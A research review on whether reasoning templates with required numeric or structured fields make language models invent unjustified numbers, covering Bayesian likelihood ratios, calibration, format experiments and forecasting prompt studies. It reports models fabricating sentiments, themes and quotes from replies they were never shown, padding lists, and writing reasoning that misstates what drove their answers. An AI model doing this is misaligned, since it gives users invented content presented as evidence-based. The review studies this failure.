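# Do structured reasoning templates make language models invent numbers they cannot justify?

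## What would make a number in a template justified?

A reasoning template is a prompt or output format that tells a language model which steps to take or which fields to fill in. People use templates to get a model to work through a question in order instead of jumping to a verdict. Many templates include quantitative fields, which must hold a number, and several common ones come from Bayesian statistics. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the specific evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence comes in.

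Suppose a manager asks a model whether a software company will miss its announced launch date, and mentions that the company's head of engineering has just resigned. The model returns this:

- Hypothesis: the launch will be late
- Prior: 20%
- Evidence: the head of engineering resigned
- Likelihood ratio: 4
- Posterior: 50%

The arithmetic is correct, and the prior might rest on something, such as a rough memory of how often such companies ship late. But nobody counted resignations at companies that shipped late and at companies that shipped on time to get the 4. A reader can't tell from the filled-in template whether the model has learned enough about software projects for 4 to be a fair summary, or wrote 4 because the template required a number and 4 is typical of the numbers that go there.

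### The odds form of Bayes' rule

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. In odds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 4 gives even odds, or 50%. A ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, or 43%, and a ratio of 5 gives 5 to 4, or 56%. The form gives no reason to choose 4 over 3 or 5, yet a manager who acts only when a delay is more likely than not would not act at 43% but would at 56%.

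The gap grows when a template includes a ratio for each piece of evidence, because the errors multiply. Three independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3 each raise the same prior to 87%. With a ratio of 5 each, they raise it to 97%, and the chance of an on-time launch falls from about one in eight to one in thirty-two.

Some likelihood ratios have a traceable source. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* starts from the same 20% prior, here for a disease, and a test that comes out positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3, which gives a posterior of 43%. Anyone who doubts the 3 can check the two rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the kinds of fact that let people with different priors agree on how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence: a known objective probability, a known frequency, or a hypothesis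 that logically entails the evidence. In one of its examples, about 57% of Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, against 5.6% of those who survived the year, so learning that someone was that old multiplies the odds that they died that year by about ten.

No such table exists for the resignation, and missing data isn't the only problem. If the launch is on time, the engineer might have left for a better job, retired on schedule, or left because the work was finished. The probability of a resignation given an on-time launch is an average over these possibilities, weighted by how plausible each one is, so the ratio already depends on someone's judgement. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017) made this point about forensic experts who give courts a ratio for a fingerprint or a fragment of glass. They argued that even career statisticians cannot identify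 one authoritative model for turning data into probabilities, so an expert who reports a ratio should also show the range of ratios that reasonable assumptions would produce. Some Bayesians reply that a ratio already contains all of its author's uncertainty, and that an error bar around it makes no sense. That may be fair for a person revising their own beliefs, but it helps much less when someone else, such as a juror or a manager, has to use the number.

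### How a model comes to write a 4

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes this process for a confidence field. After the fixed text "Confidence: ", the model has a score for each number from 0 to 100, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks one number. The model generates a likelihood ratio in a template the same way.

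The probability a model gives a token is different from a probability it writes in its answer. Suppose the model gives the token "4" a probability of 0.6 and the token "3" a probability of 0.25. Those probabilities are about which character comes next, whereas the 4, once written, is a claim about resignations and late launches. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, introduced the term "verbalized probability" for a figure that a model writes as text, and explained why it can differ from token probabilities. If a claim can be worded in many ways, each wording may get a low token probability even if the claim is secure.

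There is some evidence that token probabilities are a better measure of a model's confidence than the number it writes, but they depend heavily on the prompt. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises a review by Steyvers and Peters, who concluded that stated confidence is less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held answers from five open models fixed and changed only the text placed before them. The average token score of the same answers rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them.

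In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue that a model's stated confidence is just more text, because the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. All three have ties to a company with a stake in a rival kind of model, but some evidence supports their view. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence whether or not they are correct.

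Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, give the best reason to think that a number a model generates can carry information from an internal self-assessment. Working mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, they found that the token probabilities of an answer explained only 10% of the variation in the model's stated confidence, while internal activity recorded just after the answer explained 38%. When they transplanted that activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence dropped. But they studied a model's confidence in an answer it had just given. A likelihood ratio for a resignation is a different kind of quantity and may not be based on the same signal.

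### Scoring numbers against outcomes

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. If a model gives each of ten launches a 70% chance of being late and seven are late, its 70% is calibrated, although a real check needs far more than ten cases.

Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, applies the same idea to ranges. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) describes intervals as well calibrated when their coverage matches their nominal level. Of twenty 95% intervals, nineteen should contain the true value. If only twelve do, coverage is 60% and the intervals are too narrow.

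The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is needed because calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose one forecaster gives each of the ten launches a 70% chance of being late, while another gives 100% to the seven that turn out late and 0% to the other three. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0. Coverage has the same weakness, since a range as wide as "between zero and fifty years" will contain almost any delay.

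None of these measures applies directly to a likelihood ratio. Knowing whether the launch was late wouldn't tell us if 4 was the right ratio. We can check a ratio by counting cases, as with the medical test, or indirectly, by seeing whether posteriors computed with the model's ratios score better than the priors did.

### Four tests

A justified number should meet four conditions:

1. It predicts outcomes.
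2. It agrees with the model's other numbers.
3. It changes when relevant evidence changes, and not otherwise.
4. The final answer depends on it.

Prediction is the most important condition, but it is the hardest to check because doing so requires many resolved cases. The other conditions are useful partly because a researcher can check them before anyone knows the answers to the questions.

In the example, 20%, 4 and 50% satisfy Bayes' rule, as they must. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that had already settled on 50% could have worked backwards to a ratio that produces it. A more demanding check is to ask the model, in two fresh conversations, how probable such a resignation is at a company that will ship late and how probable it is at one that will ship on time. If the answers are 10% and 8%, the implied ratio is 1.25, and the model has no settled view that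 corresponds to the 4. A conflict like this shows that at least one of the numbers is wrong, but even consistent numbers can all be wrong.

Replacing the head of engineering with the head of catering tests whether the ratio is responsive. It should fall towards 1, the value for evidence that makes no difference. If the engineer is restored and only the company's name or the order of the fields changes, the ratio should stay about where it was originally. The direction of a change is easier to judge than its size, because there is seldom a correct amount by which everyday evidence should move the ratio. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) states this limit for probability updates.

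Dependence means that the number affects the rest of the answer. We can test this by replacing the 4 with a 1, letting the model continue from there, and seeing whether its advice to the manager changes. If the advice stays the same, the ratio didn't affect it. A made-up ratio can pass this test, and an answer that depends on one is worse than an answer that doesn't. The test only shows whether the form records the reasoning that led to the answer.

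### Rough guesses and fluent reasons

None of these conditions requires a derivation. In the philosophy of memory, *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* counts reliability as a kind of justification. By that standard, hunches that are reliably right are justified even if the person who has them cannot explain them.

A rough number can also be useful even when it is far from the true value. Moving from 20% to 50% lowers the expected Brier score whenever the true chance of delay, given the resignation, is above 35%, which corresponds to a true likelihood ratio of about 2.2. So a model that writes a likelihood ratio of 4 when the true ratio is 2.5 still improves the forecast. If the resignation has no bearing on delay, the true ratio is 1, and the same 4 worsens the expected score from 0.16 to 0.25.

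A good explanation, on the other hand, does little to justify a specific number. The model could add that senior departures disrupt planning, slow down code review and often signal internal conflict. These reasons are sensible and support a ratio above 1, but they would fit a ratio of 2 or 10 as well as they fit 4.

The explanation may not even describe how the number arose. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, discusses a study in which Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson had shoppers choose among four pairs of nylon stockings without telling them that the pairs were identical. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but when asked why, they mentioned softness or colour and never position. Nisbett and Wilson took this to show that the shoppers had no access to the real cause and offered a plausible one, though their interpretation is disputed. Vandeventer and colleagues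 cite Turpin and others' finding that the reasoning a model writes out can also misrepresent what drove its answer.

### Confabulated numbers and false precision

Psychologists and philosophers call what the shoppers did confabulation. Bortolotti favours defining it by poor grounding: a person lacks the relevant information but sincerely gives an answer anyway, when "I don't know" would have been accurate. The answer may still be true. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* similarly argues that the same confabulatory process can produce accurate or inaccurate memories.

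Researchers on language models use "confabulation" in narrower senses that conflict with each other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines it as a claim that is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it varies with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The example is a model that sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for confident errors that no rephrasing or change of settings corrects, because the model lacks the knowledge or cannot access it. By their definition, the sotorasib case is not a confabulation, since the model sometimes answers correctly. Both definitions require a known correct answer, which doesn't exist for the likelihood ratio of a resignation at one company.

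The older sense of "confabulation" works better for quantitative fields. A confabulated number is one that the model produces because the field requires it, and that does not track evidence or knowledge. It may be correct by luck. It may also be stable, if the model writes 4 for every piece of evidence that sounds moderately important.

False precision is a different fault, in which a figure is based on knowledge but is more exact, or has a narrower range, than that knowledge supports. If a model has good grounds for thinking that between 15% and 30% of such launches run late, a prior of "about 20%" is fair, but a prior of 21.7% or a 95% interval from 20% to 22% is falsely precise. Confidence scales provide a measurable example. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on a scale with 101 possible values. The models used only 15 to 28 of those values,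 and each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its answers. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better on a scale from 0 to 20, so the finer scale had added no information.

Rounding a figure or widening its interval corrects false precision without discarding the knowledge the figure is based on, but rounding doesn't help when the number is confabulated. The 4 on the manager's form is already round, and if it has no basis, changing it to "roughly 4" would not justify it.

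## Does a required field make a model answer when it has no evidence?

A researcher can test whether a form makes a model confabulate by giving the model the same information and question several times and changing only the answer format. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) did this with thirteen models, using questions that the supplied information could not answer.

In the main task, each model saw a social media post with its engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. It then had to describe how people were reacting, in one of three formats:

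- two to four sentences of prose
- JSON, a format of named fields that software can read, with an escape value in every field, so that the model could enter "insufficient_evidence" or null (empty) instead of an answer
- JSON with required fields and no escape value, in which the model had to pick a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote

The models were given no replies, so Usman counted any specific claim about the replies as fabricated. A program scored the JSON answers, and another language model judged the prose answers. The table shows the share of answers with fabricated content, from 40 trials per cell (53 for Opus 4.8 in the two JSON formats).

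| Model | Prose | Escape value | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused in 39 of 53 trials) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused in all 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The result is clearest for GPT-5.5. Its prose answers almost always included a note that it had no replies to go on. With required fields, it described opinion as "mixed", for example, and listed three themes from replies it had not been given. Only the format changed, so it must explain the difference.

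The increase was much smaller in the other models. All nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, reached a 100% fabrication rate with required fields, but eight of them had already fabricated reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers. The ninth, the smaller of two Gemma 4 models, rose from 65% to 100%. Haiku fabricated in more than half of its prose answers, but when given required fields, it wrote a paragraph explaining why it could not fill them in honestly. Opus also mostly refused the format. These refusals are honest, but a program that expects JSON can't use them.

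Usman, who worked alone, generated the posts from templates, so the 40 trials are not independent. Even if they were, 40 fabrications out of 40 would be compatible with a true fabrication rate as low as 91%. Usman reached the four commercial models through their makers' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that these would make the effect look smaller, but instructions to follow formats closely could make it look larger. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, which may behave differently.

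### How often models use an escape value

GPT-5.5 used the escape value in every trial, and Opus used it in 91%. Usman concludes that open-weight models ignore it, which is slightly too strong because the larger Gemma 4 model used it in 40% of trials and fabricated less often than it did when answering in prose. The other eight models fabricated in at least 92% of trials.

Usman then repeated the test on five open-weight models with grammar-constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the required format. The models could no longer refuse in prose, but they could still use the escape value. They fabricated in every one of about 200 trials and never used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. Two models did use it, twelve times in total, for a field about how controversial the post was. Usman takes this to mean that the models use an escape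 value only where doing so has no downside for them. A simpler explanation may be that a post's topic makes its sentiment easier to guess than its level of controversy.

A larger experiment found more favourable results for escape values. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) had eight open-weight models extract lists, such as the requests in an email or the medications in a case report, from 558 real documents. They registered their analysis plan before the full run. In some conditions, the schema (the formal description of the fields) set a minimum number of entries, which the software enforced.

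For the 105 documents with nothing to extract, an enforced minimum of one entry led models to list something in 82.4% of cases. When the models could enter "N/A", that fell to 30.0%, slightly below the 34.9% with no minimum. The "N/A" option helped less when the minimum was three or five and the document held fewer items than that, cutting the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models hardly used "N/A".

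The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Barali and Paudel included larger models, and their prompt told the models to use "N/A" when the information was missing. Their documents also contained plenty of text to copy, and most of the padding came from that text, as when one model listed the sign-off "Thanks, Alan" as a request. Usman's posts gave the models nothing comparable to copy, so anything they put in a field was invented.

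### Instructions, retries and longer reasoning

Usman told the models not to infer sentiment and to say when they had no data on reactions. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction had cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, went from 100% to 0% by entering null in every field, and Opus resisted fabricating with or without the instruction. Usman ran only ten trials per model here, so a model that fabricated in all ten could have a true rate of about 72%.

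Barali and Paudel had more success with the instruction "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." When the schema displayed a minimum but the software did not enforce it, adding this line removed the average increase in list length. But with the line, models left out 24.3% of the real items, compared with 17.0% when the schema set no minimum. Usman's instruction, by contrast, prohibited an answer without giving the model anything to enter instead.

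Retries make models more likely to list too many entries. When a reply fails a format check, many software libraries send it back to the model with the error message. Barali and Paudel did this with lists shorter than the minimum, many of which were correct. For Qwen3.5-9B, 10% of these replies had too many entries before the retry and 69% did after it. For Kimi K3, the share rose from 14% to 78%.

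Longer reasoning did not help either. When shown a minimum number of items, Qwen3.5-9B listed too many in 81–83% of cases with its reasoning mode on, compared with 43–47% with it off. In almost nine out of ten of the padded answers produced with reasoning on, a phrase search found a statement in the reasoning that the document contained too few items. GPT-5.5 was also running at high reasoning effort when it filled in all 40 of Usman's forms.

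### Fields with no room for a caveat

Usman's second task used twenty customer support tickets. Each listed details such as call length, priority and number of earlier contacts, but had only a note that nobody had transcribed the audio in place of the conversation. As before, GPT-5.5 fabricated in 0% of prose answers, 0% of answers with an escape value and 100% of answers with required fields.

Most of the fabrication occurred in the sentiment field. GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment from the fixed list in all twenty trials, but it invented complaints in three and never invented a quote. The sentiment field accepted only the listed options, whereas the quote field accepted any text, so the model could write that no quote was available.

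None of the three Claude models fabricated anything on the tickets. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned its own JSON with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. When Usman supplied the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they were not just refusing this kind of form. Sonnet's refusal is the most surprising, because it had described the imaginary replies to social media posts in 90% of trials. A model's behaviour on one form is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage inventing one person's words more than it discourages summarising a crowd.

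### Why would a format have this effect?

Usman's explanation is that developers train models to treat a format as a strict rule and abstention as a preference. Companies advertise perfect compliance with formats because a single missing bracket can break a customer's software, whereas saying "I don't know" is desirable only some of the time. When the two conflict, the model follows the format unless the developer has trained it for that conflict.

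This is an inference from behaviour, since Usman did not inspect or change any model's training. The differences within the Claude family fit it. The smallest and largest models mostly refused to fill in the required fields, while the middle one filled them in. If size alone produced resistance, the middle model's refusal rate would fall between the other two.

Two other experiments offer some indirect support, though neither measured fabrication. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared one-word answers in ordinary text with answers to the same questions in JSON, without enforcing the format. The JSON answers were more alike across models. XML, which models also learn to use when passing answers to software, had the same effect, but the data formats YAML and CSV did not. This suggests that the effect comes from training models to use software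 tools, although the material in which JSON usually appears may also contribute. *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, by Schall and de Melo, found that enforcing a format often improved the output of base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but often made instruction-tuned models worse at generating text.

The model may also treat a required field as a request for its best guess. Barali and Paudel accept that part of their effect is ordinary instruction-following, but they also show that it depends on slots the document can't fill, not just on a number appearing in the schema. A displayed minimum raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%, while the share with a displayed maximum was 35.7%. The minimum added no entries when the document already held enough items. Survey respondents can behave similarly, giving opinions about fictitious laws.

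### The older debate about formats and accuracy

Before *PhantomFill*, researchers mostly studied whether output formats made models worse at answerable questions. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that format restrictions often helped with classification but lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. Stricter restrictions generally lowered it more. One cause of the lower accuracy was the order of the fields. On a word puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the solution before the reasoning in every JSON answer, so the reasoning could not affect the solution.

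*Say What You Mean*, a reply by Kurt for .txt, a company that builds structured-output software, pointed out that some of the original JSON prompts never mentioned JSON or listed the fields. With better-matched prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with structured output than without it on all three reasoning tasks. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, confirmed this result for Llama but found an exception in GPT-4o mini. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, GPT-4o mini scored 95% in ordinary text and 90% with an enforced schema, and the gap was wider when the prompt included worked examples.

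Later experiments suggest that the loss depends on the model and how hard it finds the task. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% on hard mathematics with or without a detailed JSON form. Haiku 4.5 matched it in free text but fell to 52.5% with the form, largely because it ran out of space before finishing. Haiku recovered most of the loss when it could reason freely before filling in the form. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (*The Format Tax*, 2026) also found that separating the two steps helped, and that three of the four commercial models they tested lost little or nothing when asked for a format.

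Researchers still disagree about what causes the loss. Lee and colleagues attribute most of it to the request for a format, which lowered their open-weight models' scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for enforcing the format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse for three open-weight models on school mathematics. Asking for JSON lowered scores slightly or even raised them, while enforcing it lowered them by between 1.2 and 25.3 points.

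The practical lesson from this work is that a reasoning template should put the reasoning before the verdict. That order doesn't solve the problem in *PhantomFill*, because reasoning can improve an answer only if the model has evidence to reason from. Valid formatting is also weak evidence that the values in a form are right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on fields whose answers were in the source. The models nearly always produced valid JSON, but even the best got only 83.0% of the values exactly right on text documents.

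### Does the result carry over to numbers?

Usman scored no numeric fields, and Barali and Paudel's lists contained only text. As with the sentiment field, a model that enters 70% in a probability field has no room to add that it hasn't seen the replies. But unlike a choice from a fixed list, a probability can express uncertainty.

In one support ticket, GPT-5.5 described a customer as "frustrated" based on the ticket's high priority and three earlier contacts. Usman scored this as a fabrication because the form asked for the customer's sentiment and nobody had transcribed the call. A 70% probability of frustration, based on the same details, could still be a reasonable estimate. Someone could check it by counting how many customers were frustrated in similar tickets with transcripts.

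Some numeric fields allow a model to express ignorance better than others. In an interval field, it can give a very wide interval. A probability of 50% is a neutral entry for some yes-or-no questions, but for the software launch, where the prior was 20%, it would be a substantial claim. Because 50% is also the right answer for a fair coin, a reader can't tell whether it reflects ignorance or a well-founded even chance. A likelihood ratio of 1 means the evidence is irrelevant, which is different from not knowing how relevant it is. A field for a single quantity, such as the expected delay in days, has no neutral entry and is the closest match to Usman's sentiment field.

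*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes the closest test of a required numeric field, apart from work that forces models to supply priors for a regression. In each of 100 problems, models saw the number of cases under each of four labels and had to give the probability of each label for a new case, with no information about that case. The correct probability was the label's share of the total.

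Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities were off by an average of 2.1 percentage points without written reasoning and by less than 0.1 with it. Jev, a commercial model that returns choices and probabilities directly, picked the most likely label every time but gave it an average probability of 89%, when that label's true share averaged 36%. So the same kind of field can contain accurate probabilities or very overconfident ones. But the models could calculate the right probabilities from the counts in the prompt, so the test measured arithmetic as well as whether they avoided overconfidence.

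Data extraction comes closer to a case with no answer. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a system that extracts data from papers on solar cells. It warns that models occasionally invent plausible-looking numbers, but gives no rate. Usman says that existing benchmarks for structured output score only fields that have answers, but at least two, both called *ExtractBench* (2026), also score fields that should be null. One counts any value in such a field, including a number, as a hallucination. The other penalises such values and gives credit for a correct null. These rules suit an invoice total, which is either in the document or not, but they don't suit a prior, because the model may have useful knowledge that the document lacks.

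A direct test for probabilities would give a model Usman's posts without the replies and require it to estimate the probability that most replies are positive. Researchers could then compare its answers with the hidden replies, and with what it says in prose about how much it knows. Asking the same question repeatedly would not be enough, because a model could consistently give a probability that it has no basis for. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 400 questions ten times each, with and without the passages that contained the answers. For 41 of the questions, it was right with the passage but repeatedly gave the same wrong answer without it. For example, when asked what AFC stands for, it replied "Asian Football Confederation", although the missing passage was about American football.

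## Do templates with probability steps make forecasts more accurate?

Forecasting is a good test of template fields that require numbers, because the outcome eventually settles each question and the model can't look it up in advance. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B the same 100 yes-or-no questions with 38 different prompts. The questions came from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench and resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models could not search the web. The questions included whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024 and whether a French weather station would record a warmer day on 15 December than on 8 December.

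The control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%. Each of the other 37 prompts added an idea, such as reasoning step by step, imagining a debate or promising the model a tip. Schoenegger and colleagues calculated the difference between each forecast's Brier score and the same model's score on the same question with the control prompt. In their main analysis, which they registered in advance, they estimated each prompt's average difference using a statistical model that allows for variation between questions and between language models, and they corrected for the number of comparisons.

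No prompt beat the control in that analysis. Two were significantly worse, and one of these told the models to use Bayesian reasoning.

### What the Bayesian prompt did

The prompt required the model to start with a prior drawn from historical data or general knowledge, and then update it with more specific information about the case. After each piece, the model had to give a new posterior "using the principle behind Bayes rule". The last posterior was the forecast. The prompt did not require a likelihood ratio, so a model could go from 20% to 50% without specifying how strong the evidence was.

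This prompt made Brier scores worse by 0.030 in the main analysis and by 0.025 in a simple average. It also produced the most extreme forecasts of all 38 prompts, on average 19.9 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control.

A loss of 0.030 is large for this task. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and the four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227 across all prompts, so they beat that baseline by about 0.02 to 0.04. The Bayesian prompt removed most of that lead. For a single event, saying 87% when the true chance is 70% worsens a forecaster's expected score by about 0.03.

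In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave later Claude models about 1,500 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, again without search. All the questions resolved after June 2025. The models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the share that resolved "yes", would have scored about 0.216. The models' knowledge of the individual events improved on that score by 0.024 to 0.033, which is roughly how much the Bayesian prompt worsened scores.

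The size of the loss is uncertain because there were only 100 questions. The main analysis accounts for differences in question difficulty but assumes that a prompt has the same effect on every question, which can make a result look more certain than it is. In the simpler analysis, the evidence against the Bayesian prompt was weaker but still statistically significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.036.

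### Other prompts with numerical steps

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues gave the same questions to six models with 18 longer prompts. The two new models, o1 and o1-mini, were early reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer. The prompts included combinations of the better ones from the first study, drafts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools, and templates published by other researchers. Again, none of the prompts beat the control in the main analysis. The Bayesian prompt was not among the 18, so its poor result comes only from models without built-in reasoning.

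The table lists the prompts from both studies that bear most directly on quantitative fields. A positive change in Brier score means worse forecasts.

| What the prompt asked for | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| In how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| The historical frequency of similar events, then an adjustment | −0.011 | 15.9 |
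| A prediction interval, then a single probability | −0.006 | 15.6 |
| A probability, or "No forecast given" | 0.000 | 14.7 |
| A probability "under all circumstances" (second study) | +0.006 | – |
| A probability for each contributing event, then a combination | +0.007 | 16.7 |
| A Fermi estimate: a figure for each component, then a combination | +0.008 | 17.2 |
| A probability that doesn't unnecessarily favour round numbers | +0.011 | 14.1 |
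| Odds, then new odds under several conditions (second study) | +0.023 | – |
| A prior, then a posterior after each piece of information | +0.030 | 19.9 |

Only the last two differ from the control by more than chance would explain.

ForecastBench had published the prompt about odds, which came from superforecasters (professional-level human forecasters). The model first gave its odds for the event. It then thought of two or three statements that would make the event more or less likely if true, gave new odds assuming each was true, and finally chose odds "all things considered".

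These steps leave out numbers needed to calculate the final forecast. Suppose the chance that a software launch is late is 50% if the head of engineering resigns and 17% otherwise. If the chance of a resignation is 10%, the overall chance of a late launch is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 20%. The prompt has a step for estimating the 50%, but none for the chance of a resignation or the chance of a late launch without one. A model that blends its conditional odds into the final answer will therefore give too much weight to events that may never happen. The average forecast with this prompt was exactly 50%, while the models' averages across all prompts ranged from 41.5% to 44.8%.

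Asking for frequencies helped a little, if at all. In the simpler analysis, the first two prompts in the table improved scores by 0.019 and 0.016, and both results remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But that analysis treats four models' answers to the same question as independent, which they aren't. When Schoenegger and colleagues combined the two prompts in the second study, the gain in the main analysis was only 0.004. Both prompts had also lowered the average forecast by about 2.5 points, which improves scores on its own if the forecasts were already too high.

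Neither the interval prompt nor the warning against round numbers made a clear difference. The interval prompt is slightly odd for a yes-or-no question, since the interval can only cover the probability itself. The warning's small effect is to be expected, because moving a calibrated forecast by three points, say from 70% to 73%, worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0009. Extra digits are therefore nearly harmless to the score, even when they are false precision. Any real loss from the warning would have to come from larger changes, and the average forecast did rise from 45.3% to 47.9% under that prompt.

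Forcing an answer made little difference because the control prompt already asked for a number. The forced version added an instruction to "pick the base rate" if the model couldn't answer. When the template offered an escape value, the models left about 160 of the 400 forecasts blank, but their other forecasts were no better or worse than the control forecasts for the same questions. Whether they skipped the right questions is still unknown, and finding out would require checking if the control forecasts were especially poor on the skipped ones.

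### Why did the Bayesian prompt do worse?

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated the form of Bayesian updating without being able to reason with probabilities. They did not test this directly, because they scored only the final forecast and not the priors or the intermediate posteriors.

Their published averages do allow a partial check on what went wrong. If *d* is a forecast's distance from 50%, written as a decimal, its Brier score is:

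- 0.25 + *d*² − *d* when the forecast is on the right side of 50%
- 0.25 + *d*² + *d* when it is on the wrong side

For an 80% forecast, *d*, the distance from 50%, is 0.3. Over many forecasts, moving further from 50% always adds a penalty through *d*², so it helps only if enough of the movement is towards the right answer.

With the Bayesian prompt, the average of *d*² rose from about 0.036 to 0.063, which added a penalty of 0.027, and the simple average score worsened by 0.025. The forecasts had therefore moved much further from 50% but, on balance, not noticeably closer to the outcomes. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their forecasts more extreme, at 17.2 points from 50%, and raised the penalty by about 0.017. But the simple average score improved by 0.016, so the forecasts moved about three points closer to the outcomes.

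So more extreme forecasts alone do not explain the loss of accuracy. The step-by-step forecasts became more extreme but also better informed, while the Bayesian ones only became more extreme. The other prompt that did significantly worse had the models propose five answers and select the best. Its forecasts were about as extreme as the step-by-step ones, but on balance they moved away from the right answers.

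Double-counting evidence could make forecasts bolder without making them more accurate. The prompt asked for an update after "each new piece of information", but the models received none and had to recall evidence from the same training that had supplied the prior. In the launch example, a model might update once on the resignation and again on reports that the project is in disarray because its leader has left. If each gets a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability goes from 20% to 80%, although the second item is largely a consequence of the first. The prompt may also encourage a model to change its estimate at every step, since leaving it unchanged looks like a failure to follow the instructions.

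Imitation is also plausible, at least for the models in this experiment. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models without built-in reasoning diverged from the correct Bayesian answer after only a few observations, while modern reasoning models stayed close to it. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made perfect decisions from small sets of supplied data, though reasoning models made errors as the number of relevant features grew. A current model might therefore follow the Bayesian prompt better. But these tests supplied the data, and a model can apply Bayes' rule correctly to inputs it made up.

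The written steps may also have less to do with the forecast than they appear to. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an experiment that removed one news article at a time from a small forecasting model's prompt. Changes in the model's written reasoning correlated only weakly (0.215) with changes in its forecast.

Alternatively, the prompt may have simply raised the probabilities. Most forecasting questions resolve "no", because the event has to happen in a specific way by a specific date. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2, an older Google model, on 78 events from a prediction market for Google employees. A basic prompt scored 0.122 (lower is better), compared with 0.156 for a prompt that started from base rates and 0.190 for one that broke the event into smaller events. Pratt and colleagues suggested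 that the more elaborate prompts did worse mainly because they raised the probabilities.

Their figures support this for the breakdown prompt, whose deficit shrank from 0.067 to 0.010 when they gave equal weight to events that happened and events that didn't. With the same weighting, the base-rate prompt's deficit grew from 0.034 to 0.059, so it must have another cause.

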